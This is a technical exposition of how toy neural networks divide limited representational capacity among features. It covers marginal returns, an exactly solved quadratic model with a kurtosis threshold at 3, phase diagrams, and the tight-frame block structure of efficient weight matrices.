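The split that gives both features equal marginal returns is now the worst possible one. If a little capacity moves from feature 2 to feature 1 at that point, feature 1's marginal return rises and feature 2's falls, so the next transfer helps even more. The best allocation gives all the capacity to feature 1.

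All three rows, including the worst one, satisfy the conditions for an optimum. With increasing returns, the conditions only identify candidates, so we have to compare their losses. Improving the split in small steps would also give the wrong answer if C₁ started below 0.25, because all the capacity would end up on feature 2.

When every feature has increasing returns, m features get a capacity of 1 each and the rest get 0, so no features share capacity. If two features had fractional capacities, moving capacity from one to the other would lower the loss, so at most one feature can have a fractional capacity. A single fractional capacity is also impossible, because all the others would be 0 or 1 and the total is the whole number m.

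A linear network lies between the two cases. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, the share of feature i's variance left unexplained is 1 − C_i when the budget is fully used and the overall scale is right, so the loss is

L = Σ_i I_i (1 − C_i)

The marginal return to feature i is its importance, I_i, however much capacity it has. The m most important features have the highest returns and each get one dimension, as Baldi and Hornik's 1989 result implies. If all importances are equal, every way of dividing the budget is equally good.

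Scherlis and colleagues found in several toy models that returns diminish when features are sparse and increase when they are dense. This would explain why sharing appears as the firing probability falls. They derived this pattern exactly only for a model with quadratic activations, in which the return to a feature does not depend directly on other features' capacities. In other models, giving capacity to one feature may shift the return curves of others. The three conditions still hold at the best allocation, but a fixed set of curves is no longer enough to find it.

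### Identical features with unequal shares

The ReLU autoencoders of September 2022 do not fit the simplest version of this account, in which all features are identical and each has diminishing returns that depend only on its own capacity. The best allocation would then give every feature the same share, which is 0.075 of a dimension for 400 features in 30 dimensions. In the trained networks, over a wide range of sparsity, about 60 features had roughly half a dimension each and the others had almost none.

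*Emergent phases of superposition* reports a similar split in a much larger network, with 10,000 identical features of which 50 are active on an average input. In narrow layers, some features have vectors of similar, substantial length and the rest have vectors close to zero. An approximate formula for the loss has its minimum at a similar split, so the split is probably not a failure of training.

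The case of two features in one dimension shows how returns in such a network can rise before they fall. Let the features be so sparse that inputs with both active hardly count, and give them opposite vectors. The ReLU removes the interference on the remaining inputs, so the loss is proportional to (1 − a²)² + (1 − b²)². Setting a² = sC₁ and b² = s(1 − C₁) again, and choosing the best s, leaves

2 − 1 / (C₁² + (1 − C₁)²)

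If feature 2 starts out dedicated and feature 1 dropped, moving capacity to feature 1 in steps of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.22, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.08, until it reaches zero at an equal split. The returns increase slightly at first and then diminish. With curves like this, giving a feature a very small share uses capacity inefficiently, and it can be better to drop some identical features so that the others get a larger share.

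### Testing the two assumptions

Scherlis and colleagues point out that the three conditions would follow from any measure of capacity, not only C_i, as long as extra capacity never raises the loss and each allocation within the limits has a weight matrix that produces it.

They proved that such a matrix exists for every list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to m. The proof uses matrices whose m rows are perpendicular and have length 1. For these, WWᵀ is the identity, and C_i is simply ‖w_i‖². Now take two columns u and v, and replace them with

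u cos θ + v sin θ and v cos θ − u sin θ

The rows stay perpendicular with length 1, and the sum of the two columns' squared lengths stays the same. If v was zero, u's capacity is now split between the two features in a proportion set by θ. One such rotation produces the example's allocation of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If we start with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and two zero vectors, rotating columns 2 and 3 by 30 degrees gives w₂ = (0, 0.87) and w₃ = (0, −0.5), with squared lengths of 0.75 and 0.25.

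Splitting alone can't give three features 2/3 of a dimension each, because no two of them fit into one dimension. The proof handles such cases by adding n − m rows to W to form a square matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1. Its columns also have length 1, so the added rows alone give each feature a capacity of 1 − C_i. Splitting one dimension equally among three features gives each a capacity of 1/3, so the added rows give each 2/3, which is the triangle seen in trained networks. Together, the two steps can produce every allocation that uses the full budget. The proof shows only that a suitable matrix exists. The lengths of its vectors may work poorly for a particular loss, which is another reason to minimise over S before comparing allocations.

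The assumption that extra capacity never hurts is harder to check. Scherlis and colleagues call it intuitive and restrict their analysis to losses for which it holds. If extra capacity always helps, the best networks use their whole budget. Ivanov and colleagues tested this prediction on 3,200 ReLU autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The capacities added up to about m throughout, falling slightly short when features were very sparse.

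The test is more informative for wide layers than for narrow ones. For n random unit vectors in m dimensions, each pair has an expected squared overlap of 1/m, so each vector's capacity is about 1/(1 + (n − 1)/m). With 1,024 features, random vectors use about 99% of the budget at width 16, but only about two thirds of it at width 512. A network of width 512 that uses nearly all its capacity has therefore learned an arrangement that random vectors would not provide.

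Extra capacity sometimes does not reduce the loss. If two features always take the same value, they can share a single vector, with a capacity of 1/2 each, and a linear readout recovers both exactly. The penalty on squared weights that Kunin and colleagues studied can also leave part of the capacity budget unused.

### What capacity leaves out

Shi and colleagues object that C_i describes only the encoder, the matrix that writes features into the layer. It doesn't specify a decoder or guarantee that features can be recovered accurately. The squared correlation does involve a readout, but only one particular linear one, whereas the toy networks that succeed in sharing dimensions use a ReLU.

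An aligned pair and an antipodal pair of sparse features have the same capacities, although the network can recover both features only from the antipodal pair. Capacity can also be high when the readout is useless. A very short vector perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, but a network that reads it back with the same vector returns a value close to zero.

The optimisation partly makes up for this because it ranks allocations by their loss, which does depend on the decoder. But the capacities measured in a trained network don't show how well the network recovers each feature or whether later layers use it. Shi and colleagues also list seven quantities that researchers discuss as capacity, including the number of distinct messages a layer can hold at a given numerical precision and the number of functions a network of a given width can compute. A bound on one of these doesn't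 directly constrain the others.

The framework is also harder to apply outside toy models. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether one could change the return curves so that returns no longer diminish, to train a network without shared dimensions. The authors answered that they had no general technique for defining capacity across architectures and loss functions, so they saw no obvious way to add a term to the loss that would do this. They thought the marginal returns could be calculated directly for a single layer with known features, but in a network trained on real data, the features are not known in advance. The authors also doubted that searching for directions with unusually high returns would find them, because a mixture of several features can have a higher return than any one of them.

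## A model solved exactly: which features are dropped, shared or given a full dimension

To apply the three conditions for the best allocation, we need each feature's return curve. Scherlis and colleagues worked out these curves for a small network with quadratic activations. The curves give a formula for the best allocation, so we can calculate in advance which features this network drops, which share dimensions and which get a dimension of their own.

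### Computing squares with too few neurons

The input consists of n independent features x_i with mean 0 and variance 1, all following the same distribution. The task is to compute a single number from them,

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where the positive coefficient v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons. Each neuron squares a linear combination of the features, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a bias b:

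ŷ = ‖Wx‖² + b

The network could compute y exactly if it had n neurons, by giving each feature its own neuron with an input weight of √v_i. With fewer, it can only approximate y. The network only has to compute y, whereas the September 2022 autoencoders had to reproduce every coordinate of their input.

With one neuron and two features, the output is

(ax₁ + cx₂)² + b = a²x₁² + c²x₂² + 2ac·x₁x₂ + b

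The first two terms can match the target. The target has no x₁x₂ term, and this term vanishes from the output only if a or c is zero. For any number of neurons, the coefficient of x_i² in the output is ‖w_i‖² and the coefficient of x_i x_j is 2(w_i · w_j), so any two feature vectors that are not orthogonal add an unwanted product.

A quadratic target could also include products of different inputs, but rotating the axes turns any such target into a weighted sum of squares. Scherlis and colleagues point out that choosing a target without products amounts to defining the features as the rotated axes. The analysis then requires the coordinates along those axes to be independent. Gaussian inputs with equal variances always satisfy this, but for other distributions it is an additional assumption.

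### Two kinds of error

The network can get the coefficient of x_i² wrong by ‖w_i‖² − v_i, and it can add unwanted products. The best bias cancels the average error, so the expected squared error is the variance of what remains. Because the features are independent and have mean 0, the individual error terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The variance of x_i² is E[x_i⁴] − 1, or k − 1, where k is the kurtosis. The variance of x_i x_j is 1. The expected loss is therefore

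L = (k − 1) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

Each product has the coefficient 2(w_i · w_j), whose square is 4(w_i · w_j)², but the second sum counts every pair twice, which leaves a factor of 2. (Three intermediate lines of the published derivation contain D_ii² in the bias term, where D_ii = ‖w_i‖² − v_i. It should be D_ii, and the final formula is correct.)

Scherlis and colleagues interpret the two sums as errors in correlations. In the data, y is correlated with each x_i² and uncorrelated with every product x_i x_j. The first sum measures how far the network's output is from matching the true correlations. The second measures correlations that exist only in the network's output, which the paper calls "hallucinated".

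This loss has the same form as the linear autoencoder's, except that the kurtosis sets the relative weight of the two sums. Sparse features have a high kurtosis, so the second sum counts for less.

The reason is the same as for two features in one dimension. A wrong coefficient for x_i² causes error whenever feature i is active, but an unwanted product causes error only when both of its features are active. Unlike in the ReLU autoencoder, the sign of the overlap has no effect.

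### From lengths and angles to capacities

Write ℓ_i for the squared length ‖w_i‖². Rearranging the definition of capacity gives

Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)² = ℓ_i²/C_i − ℓ_i²

We can substitute this into the loss:

L = Σ_i [ (k − 1)(ℓ_i − v_i)² + 2ℓ_i²(1/C_i − 1) ]

The angles between the vectors no longer appear in the loss, which is now a sum with one term per feature, each containing only that feature's length and capacity. Scherlis and colleagues call this form surprising because interference is a relation between features, yet each feature's capacity includes everything about the interference that affects the loss. In the quadratic model, unlike in the ReLU autoencoder, two arrangements with the same lengths and capacities always have the same loss.

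The next step is to find the best length for a given capacity. Setting the derivative with respect to ℓ_i to zero gives

ℓ_i = (k − 1)v_i C_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

A feature with a full dimension has ℓ_i = v_i, so its coefficient is exactly right. With less capacity, the best vector is shorter, because the unwanted products grow with its length. Putting this length back into the loss leaves a contribution from feature i of

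2(k − 1)v_i²(1 − C_i) / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

This falls from (k − 1)v_i² at capacity 0 to zero at capacity 1. The rate at which it falls is the marginal return:

−∂L/∂C_i = 2[(k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)]²

This is always positive, so extra capacity lowers the loss, which was one of the two assumptions behind the general conditions. The reduction from giving one feature more capacity also does not depend on how much capacity the others have.

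This calculation treats the lengths and capacities as free choices, although some combinations do not correspond to any weight matrix. Scherlis and colleagues therefore minimise the loss first, then check whether a weight matrix with the resulting lengths and capacities exists. If one does, it has the lowest possible loss, because every weight matrix has some list of lengths and capacities and so cannot have a lower loss than the best list.

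### The threshold at kurtosis 3

The return depends on capacity only through the term (k − 3)C_i, so the shape of the curve depends on whether the kurtosis k is above or below 3. The return is (k − 1)²v_i²/2 at capacity 0, and at capacity 1 it is 2v_i² for any k.

| Kurtosis | Return at C = 0, for v = 1 | Return at C = 1, for v = 1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | rising |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | flat |
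| 11 | 50 | 2 | falling |

With rising returns, the m features with the largest v_i get one dimension each, and the network drops the rest. This allocation is still optimal with flat returns, though features of equal importance can then divide their capacity in any proportion without changing the loss. Sharing can lower the loss only when k is above 3.

At k = 3, both kinds of error have the same weight, and L is twice the squared distance between the matrix WᵀW and the diagonal matrix of importances. WᵀW has rank at most m, and the closest matrix of that rank keeps the m largest importances and sets the others to zero. A linear autoencoder does essentially the same with principal components.

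Gaussian features have a kurtosis of exactly 3. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) analysed essentially the same network with Gaussian inputs, in the limit of very many input dimensions. They let importance fall as a power of rank, so the jth direction has importance v_j = j^(−α). They proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, learns the directions one at a time, in order of importance. Each direction appears abruptly, at a time proportional to 1/v_j.

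The best network of width m fits only the top m directions, and each extra dimension goes to the next feature in the ranking. The remaining loss is proportional to the sum of v_j² over the directions left out. If α is above 1/2, this sum shrinks roughly as m^(−(2α−1)). With α = 1, for example, doubling the width about halves the remaining loss.

### Sparsity and kurtosis

Suppose a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between −a and a. Its variance is pa²/3, which equals 1 if a² = 3/p. Its fourth moment is then pa⁴/5, so

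k = 9/(5p)

A feature that is always active has a kurtosis of 1.8. As p falls, the kurtosis rises to the threshold of 3 at p = 0.6, 18 at p = 0.1 and 180 at p = 0.01.

More generally, if the active values have mean 0 and kurtosis k₀, the kurtosis of the whole feature is k = k₀/p. Sparsity therefore raises the kurtosis, but how sparse a feature must be to exceed 3 depends on the distribution of its active values. A feature that takes only the values +a and −a when active has k = 1/p and crosses the threshold at p = 1/3. If the active values are Gaussian, k = 3/p, which is above 3 for any p below 1. A feature that is never zero can also exceed the threshold. For example, the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, has a kurtosis of 6.

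Shi and colleagues caution that the threshold applies only to this loss and to independent, centred features. The inputs of the September autoencoders, for example, were never negative, so they did not have mean 0. Using the number 3 for another model would require repeating the derivation for that model.

### The formula for the best allocation

For k above 3, returns fall as capacity grows, and all shared features must have the same return μ. Comparing the formulas for length and return shows that the return also equals 2(ℓ_i/C_i)². So all shared features have the same ratio of squared length to capacity. Call this ratio λ. Solving for the capacity gives

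C_i = (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)λ) − 2/(k − 3)

If the result is negative, the capacity is 0, and if it is above 1, the capacity is 1. The requirement that the capacities add up to m determines λ. The outcome for each feature then depends on where its importance lies:

| Importance | Outcome | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| v_i ≤ 2λ/(k − 1) | dropped | 0 |
| between the two limits | shared | λC_i |
| v_i ≥ λ | dedicated | v_i |

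Scherlis and colleagues call λ a Lagrange multiplier, but in this solution the multiplier of the capacity budget, the threshold return, is μ = 2λ². The distinction matters for estimating how much a wider layer would help.

The two limits differ by a factor of (k − 1)/2, so the importances of features that share dimensions can differ by at most this factor. This factor is 5 at k = 11 and shrinks to 1 as k approaches 3, where the sharing region disappears.

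We can construct a weight matrix with these lengths and capacities. For the shared features, the existence proof for capacities gives a matrix in which each feature's squared length equals its capacity. Multiplying that matrix by √λ makes the squared lengths λC_i, as required. Each dedicated feature gets a perpendicular dimension of its own, where its length can be set to match v_i. Because the solution uses the whole budget, the capacities also equal the leverage scores, so the two definitions give the same result at the optimum.

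### Five features in two dimensions

Take k = 11, m = 2 and importances of 3, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The formula becomes

C_i = 1.25v_i/λ − 0.25

Feature 1 gets a full dimension, feature 5 is dropped, and the other three share the remaining dimension. If all five features shared, their capacities would add up to 2 at λ ≈ 2.12, but feature 1 would have a capacity of 1.52 and feature 5 one of −0.19, both outside the allowed range of 0 to 1. We therefore fix feature 1 at 1 and feature 5 at 0. The importances of the other three add up to 2.4, so 1.25 × 2.4/λ − 0.75 = 1, which gives λ ≈ 1.71. This assignment is consistent because feature 1's importance of 3 is above λ, feature 5's importance of 0.1 is below 2λ/10 ≈ 0.34, and the other three importances lie in between.

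| Feature | Importance | Capacity | Squared length | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The three shared features have the same return, μ ≈ 5.9. Feature 1 still has a return of 18 at a capacity of 1, the maximum. Giving feature 5 a small amount of capacity would lower the loss at an initial rate of only 0.5.

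The resulting network is small enough to write out in full:

ŷ = 3x₁² + (0.91x₂ + 0.76x₃ + 0.57x₄)² + b

One neuron computes the first feature's term exactly, and the other approximates three squares. Its coefficients for x₂², x₃² and x₄² are 0.82, 0.57 and 0.32, below the targets of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The shortfall is 2(λ − v_i)/(k − 3), so it is largest for the least important of the three.

The expected loss is 5.39. Unwanted products account for 3.67 of it, coefficients that are too small for 1.62, and the dropped feature for 0.10. If features 1 and 2 each had a dimension and the network dropped the others, the loss would be 10.1, so sharing cuts the loss by nearly half. A network that ignored all five features would have a loss of 110.1, so most of the reduction in loss comes from representing feature 1.

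Adding a third dimension shows the difference between λ and μ. With m = 3, feature 1 keeps its dimension, features 2, 3 and 4 share two dimensions with capacities of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.44, and feature 5 still gets no capacity. The loss falls by 3.74, to 1.65. This decrease lies between the values of μ at the two widths, 5.9 and 2.4, as it should, because μ measures the benefit of extra width. The values of λ, 1.71 and 1.09, are both far too small to explain the decrease.

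Varying the sparsity with m = 2 and the same importances shows how features begin to share:

| p | k | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | C₄ | C₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.164 | 11 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

When the kurtosis k is below 3, the two most important features use all the capacity. Features 2 and 3 can share capacity only if their importances differ by less than a factor of (k − 1)/2. Feature 2 is 1.25 times as important as feature 3, so they start sharing at k = 3.5. Feature 4 joins them at k = 5. Feature 5 joins at k = 45, which corresponds to features firing on about 4% of inputs.

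Feature 1 keeps a full dimension however sparse the features become. For very large k, the formula approaches C_i = v_i/λ, which divides the dimensions in proportion to importance. Feature 1 has more than half of the total importance, so its share of the two dimensions would be more than one.

### Features that fire at different rates

Scherlis and colleagues gave all features the same distribution. The derivation also works if each feature has its own kurtosis k_i, because each feature's fourth moment appears only in that feature's own term. We can therefore use it to study a feature that fires less often than the others but at the same strength.

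Suppose each feature is uniform between −√3 and √3 when active, so its variance is p_i. To use the formulas, we rescale each feature to variance 1, which makes its importance v_i p_i and its kurtosis 9/(5p_i). We measure its capacity with the rescaled vector. The return goes from (1.8 − p_i)²v_i²/2 at C_i = 0 to 2p_i²v_i² at C_i = 1.

For sparse features, the return's starting value hardly depends on p_i, but its final value falls with the square of p_i. With v_i = 1, the return falls from 1.4 to 0.02 at p_i = 0.1, and from 1.6 to 0.0002 at p_i = 0.01. Whether the network represents a sparse feature at all therefore depends mainly on v_i, while how much capacity the feature gets depends strongly on how often it fires. If two sparse features have the same v_i and both share dimensions, the one that fires a tenth as often gets roughly a tenth as much capacity.

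A shared feature that becomes rarer therefore keeps some capacity, though the amount shrinks smoothly towards zero. But in the September autoencoder with five features, the feature that became rarer eventually lost its capacity abruptly.

### The phase diagram

To compare their model with the phase diagrams of September 2022, Scherlis and colleagues gave one feature an importance of V and the other n − 1 features an importance of 1. If all of them share, the capacity of the first feature is

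C₁ = [(k − 3)m + 2n]V / [(k − 3)(n − 1 + V)] − 2/(k − 3)

At V = 1 this gives m/n, an equal share for everyone, as it should. Setting C₁ to 0 and to 1 gives the boundaries of the sharing region. The network drops the first feature if

V ≤ 2(n − 1) / [(k − 3)m + 2(n − 1)]

and gives it a full dimension if

V ≥ (k − 1)(n − 1) / [(k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)]

Their main example has six features in three dimensions. The boundaries are then 10/(3k + 1) and 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4).

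| p | k | Dropped if V is at most | Dedicated if V is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

In the dense part of the map, above p = 0.6, the only boundary is at V = 1. Returns to capacity increase there, so the more important feature gets all the capacity. As V passes 1, the first feature goes directly from no capacity to a full dimension.

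In the sparse part, the boundary splits in two, with a sharing region in between. As V increases across this region, the first feature's capacity grows continuously from 0 to 1. Raising V multiplies that feature's whole return curve by a constant factor, which lifts it past the threshold.

As features become sparser, the lower boundary falls towards zero, roughly as 1.85p, so even a very unimportant feature gets some capacity if all the features are sparse enough. The upper boundary approaches (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here. A feature at least 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension at every level of sparsity.

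Both boundaries start from the point V = 1, k = 3, where every feature has a constant return of 2 and every division that uses the whole budget gives the same loss. Scherlis and colleagues compare this point to a critical point in physics, where a line of sudden transitions ends and gives way to gradual change. The first feature's marginal return shows the resemblance most clearly. For k below 3, it jumps from (k − 1)²/2 to 2 as V passes 1; for features that are always active, the jump is from 0.32 to 2. The jump shrinks as k rises and disappears at k = 3, beyond which the return changes continuously. They also note that the analogy is imperfect, because the return has kinks at the edges of the sharing region and it is unclear whether the model has anything like the universal exponents that describe critical points in physical systems.

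They trained networks with six features and three neurons across the same range of sparsity and importance, and reported that the measured capacities matched the prediction.

### Comparison with the autoencoder across activations

To see how far the results from the exactly solved network extend, Scherlis and colleagues trained both their own model and the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, each with the square, the ReLU and the GeLU (a smooth function similar to the ReLU) as activation functions. In their own model, they changed the target to match the activation function, so a ReLU network had to approximate a weighted sum of ReLUs. They tested six features in three dimensions and six in five, again with one feature whose importance differed from the rest.

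Their own model gave maps of the same general shape with all three activations, and the maps for three and five dimensions looked alike. At mild sparsity, the feature switched suddenly between capacity 0 and capacity 1, and at greater sparsity a region of sharing separated the two. The return curves derived above are exact only for the square, so the similarity across activations is evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on using the square. Greater sparsity also led to more sharing in the autoencoder.

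Inside the sharing region, the feature's capacity rose steadily with importance in the networks that compute a sum, but stayed close to 1/2 over a large area in the autoencoder. In the exact solution for six features in three dimensions, capacity is near 1/2 only when V is close to 1. At p = 0.1, for instance, it lies between 0.47 and 0.53 only for V between about 0.94 and 1.06.

Scherlis and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's plateau to antipodal pairs, which give each feature half a dimension whatever its exact importance. Pairs work well in the ReLU autoencoder because a feature that fires alone causes no error in its opposite partner. In the quadratic model, an unwanted product appears only when both features are active, whatever the angle between them, so pairs don't have this advantage. All the shared features can then overlap in one large group, which allows any division of capacity.

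The sharing region was also wider in the autoencoder. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen in the quadratic model or in the autoencoder with five dimensions.

The simple losses used for the September phase diagrams, which leave out biases, suggest why. In three dimensions, six sparse features fit into three antipodal pairs. If an important feature takes a whole dimension, the remaining two dimensions can hold only four of the other five features, as two pairs. Dropping the fifth adds p/3 to the loss, whereas pairing it with the important feature adds (1 + V)p²/6. Pairing is better when V is below 2/p − 1, which is 19 at p = 0.1 and 199 at p = 0.01. In five dimensions, the other five features fit into the remaining four dimensions if two of them share one. That pair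 adds only p²/3, so the important feature gets its own dimension when V is above 1.

The two models use different scales for importance. In the autoencoder, importance multiplies the squared error directly, while in the quadratic model the loss from dropping a feature grows with v_i². So an importance ratio of 2.5 in the quadratic model corresponds to a ratio of 6.25 in the autoencoder. Even after this conversion, the quadratic model's upper boundary for six features in three dimensions stays below 6.25 at every level of sparsity, while the autoencoder's estimated boundary grows without limit as features become sparser.

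## How feature vectors are arranged to realise an allocation, 2022 to 2026

A list of capacities specifies how much of the layer each feature gets, but not where the feature vectors point. Most sets of vectors leave some of the layer's capacity unused. For example, two unit vectors 60 degrees apart in a plane have capacities of 0.8 each, which leaves 0.4 of the plane's two dimensions unused. Scherlis and colleagues call a weight matrix efficient if its capacities add up to m, the number of dimensions in the layer, and in 2022 they worked out what every efficient matrix looks like.

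### Vectors that use the whole budget

The m-by-m matrix F = WWᵀ shows where the waste comes from. For any unit vector u, uᵀFu is the sum of (u · w_j)² over all features, so it measures how heavily the feature vectors load the direction u. For the two vectors at 60 degrees, this load is 3/2 along the line halfway between them and 1/2 at right angles to that line.

The proof that capacities add up to at most m compared each C_i with the feature's leverage score, w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i. The leverage scores always add up to m if the vectors span the layer, so the capacities reach m only if every C_i equals its leverage score. That happens exactly when

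F w_i = λ w_i

for some number λ, which may differ between features. In other words, w_i is an eigenvector of F: multiplying it by F changes its length but not its direction. The denominator of C_i is w_iᵀFw_i, which is now λ‖w_i‖², so the capacity simplifies to

C_i = ‖w_i‖² / λ

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular if their eigenvalues differ, so features with different values of λ do not interfere. Features with the same λ equally load every direction in the subspace they span. Vectors that do this form a tight frame, which Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, define by the condition that WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Projecting any vector onto each vector in a tight frame, adding the results and dividing by λ recovers the original vector.

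The vectors of a tight frame need not sum to zero. For example, two perpendicular unit vectors form a tight frame in the plane, although both lie in the same quadrant. Reversing any one vector also leaves F and all the capacities unchanged.

### The block theorem

Scherlis and colleagues derived the same structure with a longer proof. In every efficient matrix, the nonzero feature vectors fall into blocks. Vectors in different blocks are perpendicular, and each block is a tight frame for its own subspace, with its own λ. Within a block, each feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its vector, and the capacities add up to the number of dimensions the block occupies. Conversely, every matrix with this structure is efficient if its blocks together span all the layer's dimensions.

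Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions, labelled rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. They constructed the vectors by hand:

| Feature | Vector | Squared length | λ | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | (1/2, √3/2, 0) | 1 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Paper | (1/2, −√3/2, 0) | 1 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Scissors | (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
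| Tails | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

F is diagonal here, with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. The triangle uses two dimensions and the opposite pair uses one, so the capacities add up to 3.

Doubling the length of both vectors in the pair multiplies their squared lengths and their λ by four, so their capacities stay at 1/2. But doubling only the scissors vector unbalances the triangle. Scissors' capacity rises to 0.89 and the other two fall to 0.44, so the triangle uses only 1.78 of its two dimensions.

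To keep the block efficient while one vector changes length, the other two have to turn. Suppose rock and paper keep a length of 1:

| Squared length of scissors | Angle between rock and paper | Capacity of scissors | Capacity of rock and of paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 104.5° | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 120° | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 138.6° | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 180° | 1 | 0.5 |

As the scissors vector lengthens, this one family of arrangements takes scissors from being dropped, to sharing dimensions with rock and paper, to having a dimension of its own. When the vector's squared length reaches 2, rock and paper point in opposite directions and scissors is perpendicular to both. Scissors then forms its own block, and lengthening its vector further doesn't change any feature's capacity.

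### Where the fractions come from

The diagonal entries of F add up to the sum of the squared lengths. If a block contains q unit vectors in d dimensions, then λd = q, so every feature in the block has a capacity of 1/λ = d/q. This gives 1/2 for a pair, 2/3 for a triangle, 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, the values seen in the trained networks of September 2022. These values arise when the blocks are small and the features in each block have equal lengths, which is natural when the features are identical. A block of 29 unit vectors in 13 dimensions would be just as efficient, with capacities of 13/29.

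Different arrangements of feature vectors can have the same capacities. For example, four unit vectors in a plane at angles of 0°, 90°, α and α + 90° form a tight frame for every α, with a capacity of 1/2 each. At α = 180° they form two opposite pairs, but at α = 45° they all lie within a 135° arc.

Eight features have the same capacities whether their vectors point to the corners of a cube or of a square antiprism. Ivanov and colleagues point out that trained networks form the antiprism, which is also the stable arrangement of eight repelling charges on a sphere. The ReLU readout may explain this directly. When one feature fires alone, interference reaches only the features whose vectors have a positive dot product with its own. In the cube, each vector has a dot product of 1/3 with three others. Turning one face by 45 degrees to form the antiprism leaves two dot products of 1/3 and adds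 two of about 0.14. The squares of these positive dot products add up to 0.33 for the cube and 0.26 for the antiprism, so the antiprism causes less error on these inputs. A negative bias shared by all eight features does not change this ranking.

### One large block or many small ones

To show that every full-budget allocation is possible, Scherlis and colleagues used matrices with perpendicular rows of equal length. The columns of such a matrix form a single tight frame, so one large block can realise any allocation that adds up to m. But the capacities then fix all the columns' lengths, apart from one common scale factor.

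With small blocks, the constraint is instead that each block's capacities must add up to a whole number. For example, two features that share one dimension can have capacities of 0.7 and 0.3, but not 0.7 and 0.4. However, the network can scale each block separately.

In the quadratic model, the best squared length of a shared feature is proportional to its capacity, so a single large block is enough to minimise the loss. In the example with five features in two dimensions, the three shared features had capacities of 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19. No smaller group of these capacities adds up to a whole number, so the three features have to form one block.

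Scherlis and colleagues write that the shared features in their model always form one block, but the loss does not always require this. With six equally important sparse features in three dimensions, three pairs of opposite vectors have the same lengths and capacities as a single block of six. The quadratic loss depends only on these lengths and capacities, so the two arrangements have the same loss.

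The autoencoder is different because it uses the same vector to encode and decode each feature, so every represented feature needs a squared length near 1, whatever its capacity. A dedicated feature and both features in an opposite pair can meet this requirement because the dedicated feature and the pair belong to different blocks. Within a single block, a feature with half the capacity of another would also have half the squared length, so the network would decode it at half the strength. Scherlis and colleagues suggested this as a likely reason for the small blocks but did not prove it.

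Lengths can't fully explain why the autoencoder forms opposite pairs, because it also forms them when all its features are identical. Sixty unit vectors in 30 dimensions can instead form one large tight frame, with the right lengths and a capacity of 1/2 each. The two arrangements differ in the signs of their overlaps. In the large frame, each vector's squared dot products with the other 59 sum to 1. If half of that sum comes from positive dot products, a feature firing alone at strength 1 causes a squared error of about 1/2 across the other features' readings, unless biases suppress it. In an opposite pair, the only overlap is negative, and the ReLU removes it.

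A standard result in geometry limits how far a network can use this. In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can have pairwise dot products that are all zero or negative, and reaching 2m requires m opposite pairs along perpendicular axes. This fits the plateau in the September 2022 runs, where 30 dimensions held about 60 features over a wide range of sparsity. To represent more than 2m features, a network must have some positive dot products and use negative biases to counter them, as it does in the pentagon.

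Below that limit, several arrangements may avoid positive overlaps. Five features in three dimensions can form a triangle and a pair, or two pairs and one dedicated feature. Both arrangements use the whole capacity budget, so capacity alone doesn't determine which one forms. With equal importance, unit vectors and no biases, their losses differ only slightly, at about 0.71p² + 0.13p³ for the triangle and pair and 0.67p² for the two pairs and dedicated feature.

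Features within a block can still cancel one another. Shi and colleagues note that when the three features of a triangle fire equally, they leave the layer at zero, as if none had fired. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which red, green and blue are the three vectors of a triangle. A dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same point in the plane, because adding equal amounts of red, green and blue changes nothing. If at most two of the three can be present, each point corresponds to only one colour.

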